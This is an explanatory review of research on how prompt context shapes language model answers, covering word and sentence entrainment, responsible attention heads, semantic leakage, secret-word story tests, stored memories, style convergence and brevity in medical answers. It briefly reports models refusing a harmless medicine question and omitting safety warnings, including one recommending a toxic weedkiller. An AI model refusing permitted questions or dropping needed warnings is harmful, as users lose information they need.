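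Yan and colleagues found that in English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model trained to predict such text should therefore learn to repeat words. This tendency also helps explain how demonstrations teach a format. In a multiple-choice test, LLaMA-65B kept choosing from A, B, C and D even after the researchers had masked the content of the example questions and options. It chose from those letters much less often when they replaced the option letters and the word "Answer:", which recurred in every example.

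Repetition may reinforce plausible sentences more than implausible ones. The 2022 paper *Learning to Break the Loop* sorted sentences by their initial probability and found that the more probable ones gained more from repetition. But in the larger models that Yan and colleagues tested, even strings of random words approached a probability of 1 after ten repeats.

Speech models show the same tendency. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, studied models that listen and speak at the same time. They inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repeats in both models they tested this way.

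### Measuring entrainment for a whole sentence

Since people usually read whole sentences, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measure from single words. They take a sentence from the context and calculate how probable it is as the model's answer, with and without that context. For a sentence c of n tokens and a query q, the measure is:

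E = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [log P(c<sub>i</sub> | c, q, c<sub>1</sub> … c<sub>i−1</sub>) − log P(c<sub>i</sub> | q, c<sub>1</sub> … c<sub>i−1</sub>)]

This is the mean log-probability of the sentence's tokens with the context, minus the mean without it. Dividing by n makes long and short sentences comparable.

Suppose the context is "Tea cures colds." and the query asks whether honey eases a cough. The table gives invented probabilities for each token if the model answered by repeating the sentence about tea.

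| Token | Probability without the context | Probability with it | Log-probability without | Log-probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.01 | 0.08 | −4.61 | −2.53 |
| cures | 0.02 | 0.40 | −3.91 | −0.92 |
| colds | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.30 | −0.22 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Mean | | | −2.88 | −0.94 |

The entrainment is −0.94 − (−2.88) = 1.94, so each token has become about seven times as probable on average. These gains multiply over the sentence, so its total probability rises from one in 100,000 to about 2.3%, a roughly 2,300-fold increase.

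This measure does not separate entrainment from induction. Once the answer has begun with "Tea", an induction head can match it to the earlier "Tea" in the prompt and copy the word that followed, "cures". This problem affects every token after the first, so the sentence-level figures probably combine both kinds of copying.

### Facts, opinions and model size

Liu and Chu tested 26 open models from seven families, with up to 72 billion weights. One task used the same collection of facts that Niu and colleagues used. The other used 135 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, with a supporting and an opposing statement for each question. In both tasks, the models gave a sentence a higher probability as an answer when it appeared in the prompt.

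On the factual task, Liu and Chu also let six models answer freely and checked their accuracy. The true statements were about a different subject from the question, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, while the false ones were about the same subject, such as "Tokyo is part of France".

| Model | No context | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
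| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-trained | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

True statements test distraction better than false ones. A model that answers "France" after reading that Tokyo is in France may be copying, or it may be using the prompt as a source of information, which is often what users want. With true statements, the base models lost between 13 and 49 percentage points, while the instruction-trained models lost at most about 7. The base models may have lost points partly because they didn't treat the query as something to answer.

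The survey results are harder to interpret. Liu and Chu classified each free answer as closer to the supporting or the opposing statement, then checked whether an opinion on a different question changed the classification. Models that originally gave a supporting answer kept their position 82.1% of the time after a supporting opinion and 73.4% after an opposing one. Models that originally gave an opposing answer kept theirs 63.6% of the time after an opposing opinion and 54.9% after a supporting one. The opinion's direction therefore made a difference of about 9 percentage points in both cases. Many answers changed even when the opinion was on the same side, so some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the view expressed.

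Sentence-level entrainment generally fell as models grew, but not by much. On the survey, it fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion weights) to 3.35 in the largest (32 billion). This means the context made each token of a repeated sentence about 50 times as probable in the smallest model and about 29 times as probable in the largest. For false factual statements, entrainment rose slightly with model size. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that it also rose with model size for random words in two older model families.

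### Finding the responsible attention heads

Niu and colleagues next looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that cause entrainment. The model has 1,024 attention heads, too many to test every combination, so the researchers used a method called learned masking. They gave each head a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0, and an adjustable number that sets how likely the switch is to be on. They trained only these numbers and left the model's weights unchanged. The training favoured settings in which the correct word had a higher logit than the planted one, with a penalty for each head switched off. They then tested the resulting settings on questions they had not used in training.

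For capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. With these heads switched off, a related sentence raised the planted capital's logit by 0.1, compared with 4.2 in the unmodified model. The planted capital's average rank with the context fell from about 38th to 1,290th. The sentence still raised the correct capital's logit, so switching off the heads removed most of the copying without stopping the context from helping.

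Across the 15 kinds of fact, the searches selected about 3% to 10% of the heads. Removing these heads had fairly small side effects on most tests. With five examples in the prompt, the correct translation was among the model's top three options 97.2% of the time, down from 98.6%. Removing induction heads does more damage, which suggests that learning from examples does not rely heavily on the entrainment heads.

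The damage was greater on some questions when only the top answer counted. When asked which country a landmark is in, the model ranked the correct answer first 72.0% of the time before the change and 54.5% after it. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unreliable because some questions have several good answers, but a landmark is rarely in more than one country.

Liu and Chu used a similar search for whole sentences. They ran it separately for 16 kinds of fact, then identified the heads selected in at least half of the searches. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's total. Switching them off reduced average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Switching off the separate set for each kind of fact reduced entrainment further, to 0.05.

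Accuracy improved much less. In this test, a true but irrelevant statement lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Switching off the shared heads raised it only to 64.5%, and switching off the separate sets raised it only to 62.1%. Either copying caused only a small part of the lost accuracy, or removing the heads damaged something else that the models needed. There is some evidence of damage, since switching off the separate sets lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points even without context. Switching off the shared heads lowered it by 2.3 points, mostly in the base models.

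### Specific or shared heads

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to one kind of fact, because their search selected a different set for each kind. Their own checks weaken this conclusion. When they repeated the search for capital cities five times, any two of the resulting sets shared only 32% to 55% of their combined heads, so finding different sets for capitals and currencies is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. For largest cities, the heads found for capitals also worked almost as well as the heads found for largest cities.

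Zheng and Shi tested the question directly in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (October 2026). They used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", covering 19 kinds of relation, including capitals, tools, materials and types of animal. They selected 80 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for each relation, and a general set of 80 by searching over all the relations together. Of the heads in the general set, 75 also appeared in at least one of the single-relation sets.

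To compare the sets, Zheng and Shi measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead returned when they switched the heads off. A score of 1 means the lead returned to its original size, and a higher score means it grew larger. The general set scored 1.46, and the relation-specific sets averaged 1.40. Heads that the narrower searches had rarely selected scored 0.08. Zheng and Shi also tried a gentler method, replacing the general set's outputs with those from a prompt without the distracting sentence, and this recovered about 60% of the lost lead.

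Specific heads still mattered to some extent. A set found for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on similar ones and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi describe a shared core with smaller specialised parts, and they found much the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Switching off the general set also did less harm on ordinary questions than switching off a specific set. The correct answer was among the top three options 84.1% of the time with the general set off, 78.5% on average with a specific set off, and 82.9% in the unmodified model. On harder tests that included made-up labels, however, switching off the general set reduced top-ten accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0%, so doing this probably also removes some useful learning from the prompt.

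### What small open models can show about larger assistants

All the entrainment heads described here were found in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Researchers need access to a model's internal computations to switch its heads off, and the companies that make the largest assistants do not publish their models' weights. Experiments on small open models can show that entrainment has an identifiable cause in at least some models of this general kind. They can also show that a change in probability may not change the answer, which is hard to see from answers alone.

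They can't show how strong the effect is in a much larger assistant. The trends with size are modest and partly contradictory, and the effect of instruction training varied widely across only three model families. Outsiders can still test a closed model's behaviour, as Zhu and colleagues did with GPT-5.5. These tests can show whether the answer changed, but not whether copying, trust in the prompt or something else caused the change.

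The prompts were also much simpler than real conversations. Most contained one short statement before one factual question, often with a single-token answer. Liu and Chu switched off the Qwen3 models' option to write out their reasoning before answering. An assistant that reasons first might identify an example as irrelevant to the question. But if its reasoning repeated the example's words, they would appear in the context again, closer to the answer.

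## Subject matter that reappears in unrelated answers

The subject of a prompt can influence an answer even when the answer repeats none of the prompt's words. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4o with "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and it answered "eucalyptus leaves". That answer fits koalas, which eat eucalyptus, rather than a person who likes them. The researchers named this effect semantic leakage, meaning that irrelevant subject matter in a prompt influences the themes of the answer.

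A single example can mislead. Another prompt said that a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and hurt herself the next day, and GPT-4o added that she had hurt her ankle. The literal meaning of "feet" may have influenced this answer, but ankle injuries are common anyway.

### Measuring semantic leakage

Gonen and colleagues therefore compared answers with and without the irrelevant concept. They wrote 109 test prompts and paired each with a control prompt. For the koala prompt, the control was just "His favorite food is". They used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to measure which of the two answers was closer to "koalas". The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the test answer was closer, with ties counted as half. A model with no leakage would score about 50%.

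The 13 models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their average Leak-Rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and which of three embedding methods the researchers used. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85%. It also leaked in Chinese and Hebrew.

These rates measure how often the answer moved towards the concept, but not how far. A rate of 75% could mean that half of the answers were clearly influenced and the rest split evenly, or that most answers shifted slightly. The embedding methods may also exaggerate the effect a little. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose compared the answers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and their judgements gave a rate of 66.7%, while the automatic methods gave 71% to 77%.

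Instruction-trained Llama models generally leaked more of the prompt's subject matter into unrelated answers than the base models did. Gonen and colleagues suggest this is because instruction training rewards specific, informative answers, and a theme from the prompt is an easy source of detail, but they did not test this explanation. In Liu and Chu's factual tests, however, instruction training made models better at ignoring irrelevant statements.

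### Copying, relevant context and social bias

Contextual entrainment makes the prompt's own words more probable, whereas semantic leakage can introduce related words that the prompt doesn't contain, such as "eucalyptus" in the koala example. The Leak-Rate can't separate the two effects because a repeated word is as close to the concept as any answer can be. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) found that much of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's high score came from repetition. For instance, the model put "tangerine orange" candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing.

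Leakage can be hard to distinguish from the sensible use of context. In one prompt, Gonen and colleagues told Llama-3-8B-Instruct that a man watched a flamenco concert, then asked it what he had for dinner. The model answered "paella", a reasonable guess if the concert was in Spain. A model might likewise treat a liking for koalas as a clue to someone's personality.

Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this possibility by naming a different person in each sentence, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked well above chance, and four leaked more when the names differed than when they matched. Building a profile of Michael can't explain this, since the prompt contains no information about him. But writers seldom put two unrelated sentences side by side, so the models may still have inferred that koalas had something to do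 with the food. Smilga defends leakage on related grounds, arguing that it can make a text more coherent and varied.

Leakage also overlaps with social bias, a tendency to associate groups of people with particular traits or roles, when the leaked association is a stereotype. A model that completes "She works at the hospital as a" with "nurse" may show social bias even though the prompt contains nothing irrelevant, while leakage that produces "eucalyptus leaves" involves no stereotype about people. Chen and colleagues asked models for the likely gender of someone who had encountered a gender-stereotyped concept, for example by walking past a shop. Concepts associated with women, such as a cosmetics store, raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, encountering one had 73% of the effect of engaging with it, for example by shopping at the store.

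### A secret word and a story

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested whether leading models could keep a subject out of their writing when the prompt told them to. The researchers gave each model a secret word, such as "violin", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model, usually another copy of the writer, read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one whose secret was a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

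Many stories contained the theme of their secret word, though none contained the word itself. When the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a stringed instrument with a bow. The table shows how often the reader chose the correct story. In the first and last columns, the word was in the system prompt. In the last column, the model also received a stricter instruction to avoid any associated themes, imagery or word choices.

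| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Same, with the word in the user's message | Told to avoid the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 88.6% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 79.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 93.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 86.9% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | – | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | – | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 55.5% | 8.8% |

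Each percentage in the table comes from about 400 comparisons, but these seem to involve only 15 stories per model, one for each secret word. Fifteen stories form 105 pairs, and testing each pair in both orders and with either word gives 420 comparisons. A few unusual stories could therefore move a score by several points. The main result is still fairly secure, because it held for two other sets of 15 words. With randomly chosen nouns such as "panel" and "banker", the four models at the top of the table scored between 60% and 70%. Words like "lighthouse" probably leak more because they can easily serve as a story's setting.

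Other models could also detect the theme. Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 86.7% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did. In a harder test, the reading model got one story and up to 20 guesses at the word. It guessed correctly in 45 of 210 attempts, including 14 of the 30 with stories by Opus.

Developers rarely ask a model to keep the subject of its examples secret, so the most relevant condition may be one in which Holtzman and West left out the secrecy instruction. The prompt contained only "Your word is" and the word. Four of the five models tested this way scored between 97% and 100%, while Opus stayed at 78%. However, these scores are an upper limit, because someone who receives a word and then a request for a story could reasonably conclude that the story should be about the word. A demonstration about the size of the sun gives no similar reason to mention the sun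 when the next question is about medicines.

Leakage increased in all five models when the word was in the user's message instead of the system prompt. Holtzman and West did not establish why. The models may treat the user's message as more closely connected to the requested story, or the word may have more influence when it is nearer to the request. Either explanation would matter for demonstrations, which developers often put in the user's message or in earlier turns of the chat.

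### Avoiding a theme and replacing it

When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid the theme, the reader usually chose the wrong story. For the secret "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over ninety. The story that avoided patience looked less patient than a story that avoided some other word. Reversing every choice would have made the reader right 75% of the time for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4. For DeepSeek, the reader's score was close to chance.

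Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret word was. When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead, so anyone who had read the other stories could have guessed the word from the missing lighthouse.

Avoidance made the word harder to guess. Readers given no options named it in only 2 of 210 attempts, down from 45. Telling the reader to look for conspicuous absences raised the score to 59.5% for Opus and 69.8% for Grok, but left most of the others below 50%. In ordinary prompts, an instruction to ignore the subject of the examples might push an answer away from that subject instead of leaving it unaffected, although nobody seems to have tested this with demonstrations.

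Telling a model to avoid a subject doesn't always move its answers away from that subject. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe, for example, an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear. The model never used the forbidden words, but its descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept (by only 0.012 on a similarity measure) than descriptions written without any ban. The researchers could also detect the concept in the model's internal activity, though less strongly than when they had asked the model to include it. The effect may have run the other way in the story task because a story can be about anything, so it can move far from patience, whereas a description of the Arctic has to stay fairly close to polar bears.

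Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a second, unrelated word. With Llama 4, the reader's score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while the decoy leaked at 71%. The real secret also leaked less in Opus and DeepSeek, by 16 to 19 percentage points, but the decoy did not reduce the leak in Sonnet. Readers guessing freely named the real secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes towards one concept at a time. But with counts this low, chance would produce only one or two trials with both words, so finding none is weak evidence.

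### Short jokes, essays and stock replies

The prompt's topic did not leak into short jokes. When Holtzman and West asked for a joke, the answers averaged about 12 words, and the five main models scored between 46% and 55%. The topic did leak into jokes of three or four paragraphs in several models, with scores of 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. Length may explain the difference, since a short answer leaves less room for settings and images, but the result for short jokes may not mean that the quiz developer's short answers are safe from topical influence.

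But the short jokes were also stock jokes. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus told the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. For the other four, it told a library joke that it also used when there was no secret. An answer of any length can't reveal anything about the prompt if it is the same for every prompt. The long jokes don't settle which explanation is right, because asking for a long setup also makes a stock joke less likely.

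Length alone does not seem to be enough to cause leakage. Holtzman and West asked for five-paragraph essays on any topic, which averaged about 380 words, compared with 450 for the stories. Llama 4 scored 71.4%, partly because it wrote about subjects such as live music when the secret was "violin", but the other four models scored between 45% and 53%. Holtzman and West think the rigid structure of an essay limits the influence of a theme. The models may also tend to repeat certain essay topics, much as they repeat certain jokes.

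Leakage doesn't require a long answer either. Most of Gonen and colleagues' prompts called for only a few words, and Smilga limited answers to ten tokens, yet subject matter from the prompts leaked into the answers in both studies. For example, GPT-4o gave a man who likes yellow the occupation "school bus driver". The comparison with the jokes is imperfect, because these prompts did not tell the model to hide anything.

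The number of answers the model rates as about equally good seems to matter more. A man's occupation could be almost anything, so a weak association with yellow can decide it, while the size of the sun has one correct answer. The question about the two medicines is somewhere in between. The drugs' effects should determine whether the answer is yes or no, but the model can explain the risk with various examples or comparisons. One of the six trivia questions was about bacteria, so the model might use an antibiotic as its example, which would be harmless unless the user took it as advice about their own medicines.

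### Leakage and copying as models grow

In Holtzman and West's tests, thematic leakage rose sharply with model size in two families. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Gemma 3 scores rose from 59% at 4 billion weights to 83% or 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Literal copying often fell as model size increased. The table compares these results with others for the smallest and largest models in each test. In the last four rows, a higher number means the context made the text more probable.

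| Study | What it measured | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and West | Correct choice of story, Gemma 3 | 59% (4 billion) | 83–84% (27 billion) |
| Smilga | Leak-Rate on colour prompts, Qwen2.5 | 60.7% (0.5 billion) | 73.4% (7 billion) |
| Liu and Chu | Gain for an opinion repeated from the prompt, Qwen3 | 3.91 (0.6 billion) | 3.35 (32 billion) |
| Liu and Chu | Gain for an opinion absent from the prompt, Qwen3 | 0.06 (0.6 billion) | 0.27 (32 billion) |
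| Kukreja and colleagues | Gain for a word from a false statement, Cerebras-GPT | 9.69 (0.1 billion) | 2.30 (13 billion) |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Gain for a random word, Cerebras-GPT | 0.82 (0.1 billion) | 1.97 (13 billion) |

The two trends can coexist because they concern different text. Liu and Chu measured both in the same models. In their survey tests, the prompt contained an opinion and then asked a different question. As models grew, the gain for repeating the opinion fell, while the gain for a supporting answer to the question rose. They also scored a sentence they defined as the opposite view on the opinion's subject, which neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question. Its gain rose from roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models, where each token became about 1.5 to 1.8 times as probable, to 0.8–1.0 in the largest, where each became about 2.2 to 2.7 times as probable.

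Liu and Chu attribute this to larger models being better at extracting the topic or style of a text and applying it to new sentences. That would also account for Holtzman and West's results, because a model must know what goes with violins to write a story about one without using the word. Smilga saw something similar in very small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote that a woman saw a tree in the yard whether the house in the prompt was black, green, brown or orange. The 7-billion-weight model gave a different continuation for each colour, including a squirrel on the roof of the brown house. The smallest model leaked less partly because it used less of the context.

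This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Two opposing opinions on the same subject share many words, so part of the gain that Liu and Chu attribute to topic may be copying. Even in the largest models, an exact repeat of the opinion still gained far more than any other sentence. Literal copying also does not always decline as models grow. Kukreja and colleagues found that words from irrelevant facts, like random words, gained more in larger models, whereas words from related or false statements gained less. They suggest that larger models are better both at continuing patterns and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they learned in training, and that random words are not filtered out because they make no claim.

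The sharp rise in Holtzman and West's tests may also be partly due to their method. If the small models read their own stories, as was usual in the study, they may have missed themes that a better reader would have noticed. The choice of reader matters, since Opus matched its own stories 78% of the time and DeepSeek matched them 67% of the time. Holtzman and West report results from outside readers only for the five main models. Other measures show a weaker trend. In Smilga's tests, the 3-billion-weight model often scored higher than the larger one, largely through repetition. Gonen and colleagues' Leak-Rates changed by only a few points between Llama models of 7 and 70 billion weights.

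### Stored memories and themed examples

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests that plant a single word or fact. A more realistic case is a chat assistant that stores facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of such memories, each followed by a question about another part of the user's life. A judging model decided whether irrelevant memories had inappropriately influenced the answer. The median failure rate was 53%, and in some of the worst cases, memories about education affected answers about health.

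This figure shows that the problem extends beyond koalas and violins, but it doesn't measure how often assistants fail in everyday use, because the researchers searched automatically for memories and questions that caused failures. The layout of the memories matters too. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the same memories by subject instead of listing them together, and their best layout reduced this kind of leakage by 8.8% on average across seven models.

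Unlike demonstrations, memories describe the user and don't show how to answer a question. A model therefore has some reason to consult them. A cleaner test would change only the demonstrations' topic. Kweon and colleagues varied the topics of demonstrations, but they measured whether the answers were correct and did not look for themes carried over from the examples.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) ran a small side experiment in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They gave base models three example metaphors, such as "Love is a battlefield where nobody wins", and asked them to complete others about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When they replaced the examples with ones about nature, the models compared things to mist, seeds and fog more often. The task and the basic sentence form stayed the same, so the subject of the examples probably caused much of the shift.

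This result also qualifies the idea that stock replies protect against leakage. Base models strongly favour certain metaphors. For example, when the prompt began like an assistant's reply, Llama-3.1-8B compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Themed examples could still change which comparisons the models used. Familiar metaphors in the examples made the answers more alike, and unusual ones made them somewhat more varied, so the examples can affect how readily a model gives a stock reply.

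The experiment is limited evidence about chat assistants because the models had no instruction training, and because a list that begins with three nature metaphors might reasonably continue with a fourth. A closer test for the quiz developer would compare six one-line questions about astronomy with six about cookery, matched for length and difficulty, and put the same question about medicines after each set. Any consistent difference in the answers' themes would then come from the subject of the examples.

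## Imitated style and length, and what a short safety answer leaves out

The six trivia answers are short, and the reply about the medicines may be just as short if the model's style shifts towards that of the preceding text. Researchers call this shift linguistic convergence, a term from research on human conversation, where people often drift towards each other's sentence length and choice of small words.

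### Measuring convergence in conversations

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave each model at least five turns of a conversation and had it write one speaker's remaining turns. The conversations came from film scripts, radio interviews and dialogues written by English learners. The 16 models were base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

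The researchers compared each reply with the other speaker's previous turn on four features: length, the use of function words such as pronouns and articles, shared proper nouns, and the proportion of words that were new. For length, they used this formula, in which a and b are the lengths of the two turns:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Two turns of equal length score 1, and a 20-word reply to a five-word turn scores 0.4. Some similarity arises by chance, because most turns in a film script are short. To account for this, the researchers used a random control, in which they replaced the reply with a turn from another conversation. They also used the original speaker's reply as a human baseline. A model has over-converged if its replies are significantly closer to the previous turn than the human replies were. The table shows how often each result occurred across the 48 combinations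 of model and collection.

| Feature | Closer than a random turn | Closer than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81.3% | 62.5% |
| Function words | 91.7% | 10.4% to 56.3%, depending on the kind of word |
| Proper nouns | 100% | 35.4% |
| Few new words | 85.4% | 79.2% |

The figure for over-convergence in length may be too high because the researchers limited each reply to 40 tokens, while turns in the radio interviews averaged 48 words. A guest often answers a short question at length, so a reply that stops at 40 tokens will be closer to the question's length even if the model isn't imitating it. A model can also match the previous turn because both lack a certain kind of word. The largest base Llama model underused words such as "some" about equally whether or not the previous turn contained one, so it matched the many turns that had none.

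Instruction-trained models generally converged less than base models, although they repeated proper nouns more than people did. Larger models converged slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People's turns were more like their own earlier turns than like the other speaker's, and the models' first replies mostly resembled the earlier turns of the speaker they had replaced. This is the most relevant result for the quiz developer. If the developer presents the six trivia answers as earlier assistant turns, they may influence the length of the next answer more than the user's writing does. This is an extrapolation, because the conversations contained few requests for information.

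### Restyled demonstrations

In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the style of demonstrations. They took 20 ordinary questions with answers and 20 harmful requests with suitable refusals, and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in several styles. They then put one demonstration before each test question and had a judging model score the resulting answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, factual accuracy, depth, engagement, clarity and safety. The table shows the average change in two of these scores compared with using no demonstration.

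| Style of the example answer | Accuracy, ordinary example | Safety, ordinary example | Accuracy, harmful-request example | Safety, harmful-request example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.77 | +0.08 | +1.00 | +1.93 |
| Introduction, steps and summary | +1.18 | −0.01 | +1.04 | +0.04 |
| Lengthy | +1.37 | +0.07 | +1.10 | +0.11 |
| Human-like tone | +1.25 | +0.15 | +1.01 | +0.29 |
| All three styles together | +1.26 | +0.14 | +1.05 | +0.31 |
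| Refusal with useful information | – | – | +0.94 | +2.19 |

Long ordinary examples helped accuracy most and also increased depth. Ordinary examples did not improve safety much in any style. Safety improved with examples that declined a harmful request and then offered something useful, such as advice to talk to a counsellor. The original refusals already mostly followed this pattern, so rewriting them in the refusal style raised safety by only 0.26. Rewriting them in any other style removed most of the benefit, perhaps because the refusal became less prominent or disappeared.

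Hua and colleagues then searched for the best sets of three demonstrations and found a trade-off. With three ordinary examples in the combined style, Llama-2-7B scored 3.82 for depth and 2.81 for safety. With two such examples and one refusal, depth fell to 3.69 and safety rose to 4.45. Mistral-7B lost 0.26 in depth and gained 0.76 in safety. Hua and colleagues describe this as a conflict between factuality and safety, but they use "factuality" for all five scores other than safety. Factual accuracy changed little, rising by 0.08 in Llama and falling by 0.06 in Mistral. The losses were mainly in depth and helpfulness, and they were small.

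The experiment also provides evidence that models imitate length. Llama-2-7B wrote 212 words on average with no examples, 303 with the three long ones, and 238 when a refusal replaced one of them.

These were old base models without safety training, so one example refusal probably taught them to do something current assistants already do. "Safety" here mostly means declining malicious requests. The question about the medicines is not malicious, so a demonstration that made the model more likely to refuse it would make the answer worse.

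### Four short replies about the medicines

Suppose the two medicines are safe together for most adults but dangerous for people with kidney disease. After six one-line answers, the model might give any of these replies.

| Reply | Example | Whom it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | "Yes, unless you have kidney disease." | Nobody, if no other condition matters |
| Short, without its warning | "Yes." | People with kidney disease |
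| Short and wrong | "No, never." | People who stop taking a medicine they need |
| Short refusal | "I can't advise on medicines." | People who can't easily ask a doctor or pharmacist |

The correct reply is only six words long, so a short answer isn't necessarily unsafe. Long answers have their own drawbacks, and assistants often add unnecessary words. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that many models add context and qualifiers even to questions chosen because a short answer is enough.

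The bare "Yes" is correct for most users, which makes the omission hard to notice. A user with kidney disease sees a confident answer and no sign that anything is missing. The developer may also miss it, since a test with a typical user would mark the answer as correct. Users can at least check a wrong answer against a leaflet, but the error is more dangerous if the model says "Yes" about two medicines that nobody should combine.

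The refusal leaves the user no worse informed, so its harm depends on what else the user can do. Someone in a pharmacy can ask the pharmacist and loses very little, but someone who has to decide at night, far from any clinic, may guess.

Adding a warning does not always fix a bad answer. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test in which patients press a model to accept unsafe medical beliefs, found that unsafe answers usually did more than omit information. Many mentioned a risk or recommended professional care but still gave the patient conditional permission to go ahead. A reply such as "Yes, but be careful" about a dangerous combination should therefore count as wrong.

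### Warnings and disclaimers

A warning states a condition or symptom that should change what the user does, while a disclaimer says only that the model is not a doctor or can't give medical advice. *OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an example from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with grading criteria, in which a user asks how to fix neck pain from looking at a phone. An answer loses five points for not advising the user to seek help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse or if numbness develops.

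Medical disclaimers have become rare even without short examples in the prompt. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. Advice to see a professional is still common. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a judging model found such advice in 85% of 35,055 answers about mental health treatment from 41 models, and a disclaimer in 11%. A missing disclaimer is therefore weak evidence that the trivia examples affected the answer. Before attributing a missing warning to the examples, a tester would need to know how often the same model includes that warning in a fresh chat without them.

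Important omissions are common even in fresh chats. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists, with physicians rating thousands of possible recommendations. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it, so the true share of omissions may be lower. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models, so refusing can also lead to harm.

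Omissions seem to make up a smaller share of failures in ordinary use. Among real health conversations with ChatGPT in four countries, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) reports 36 cases of wrong or directly harmful guidance and nine of missing safety warnings. In one of the nine, ChatGPT recommended paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller, to an untrained user without mentioning its toxicity or protective equipment. The two studies define their categories differently. For instance, an answer about chest pain that left out the signs of a heart problem was counted as playing down the danger, though it was also an omission.

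### What happens when a prompt asks for brevity

Most research on short answers uses instructed brevity, where the prompt includes an instruction to be brief. Demonstrated brevity, as in the quiz prompt, comes from short examples alone.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that telling models to be brief can make them worse at correcting false premises. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 17 models factual questions, some of them based on satire or misinformation. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. A model can answer in one word by naming a country, but to be correct it has to reject the question. With instructions such as "Answer the question briefly", 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation than with neutral instructions, by as much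 as 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves too little room for nuance or justification. This can't be the whole explanation, because "No country does; that story is satire" is also brief, and six models showed no significant effect.

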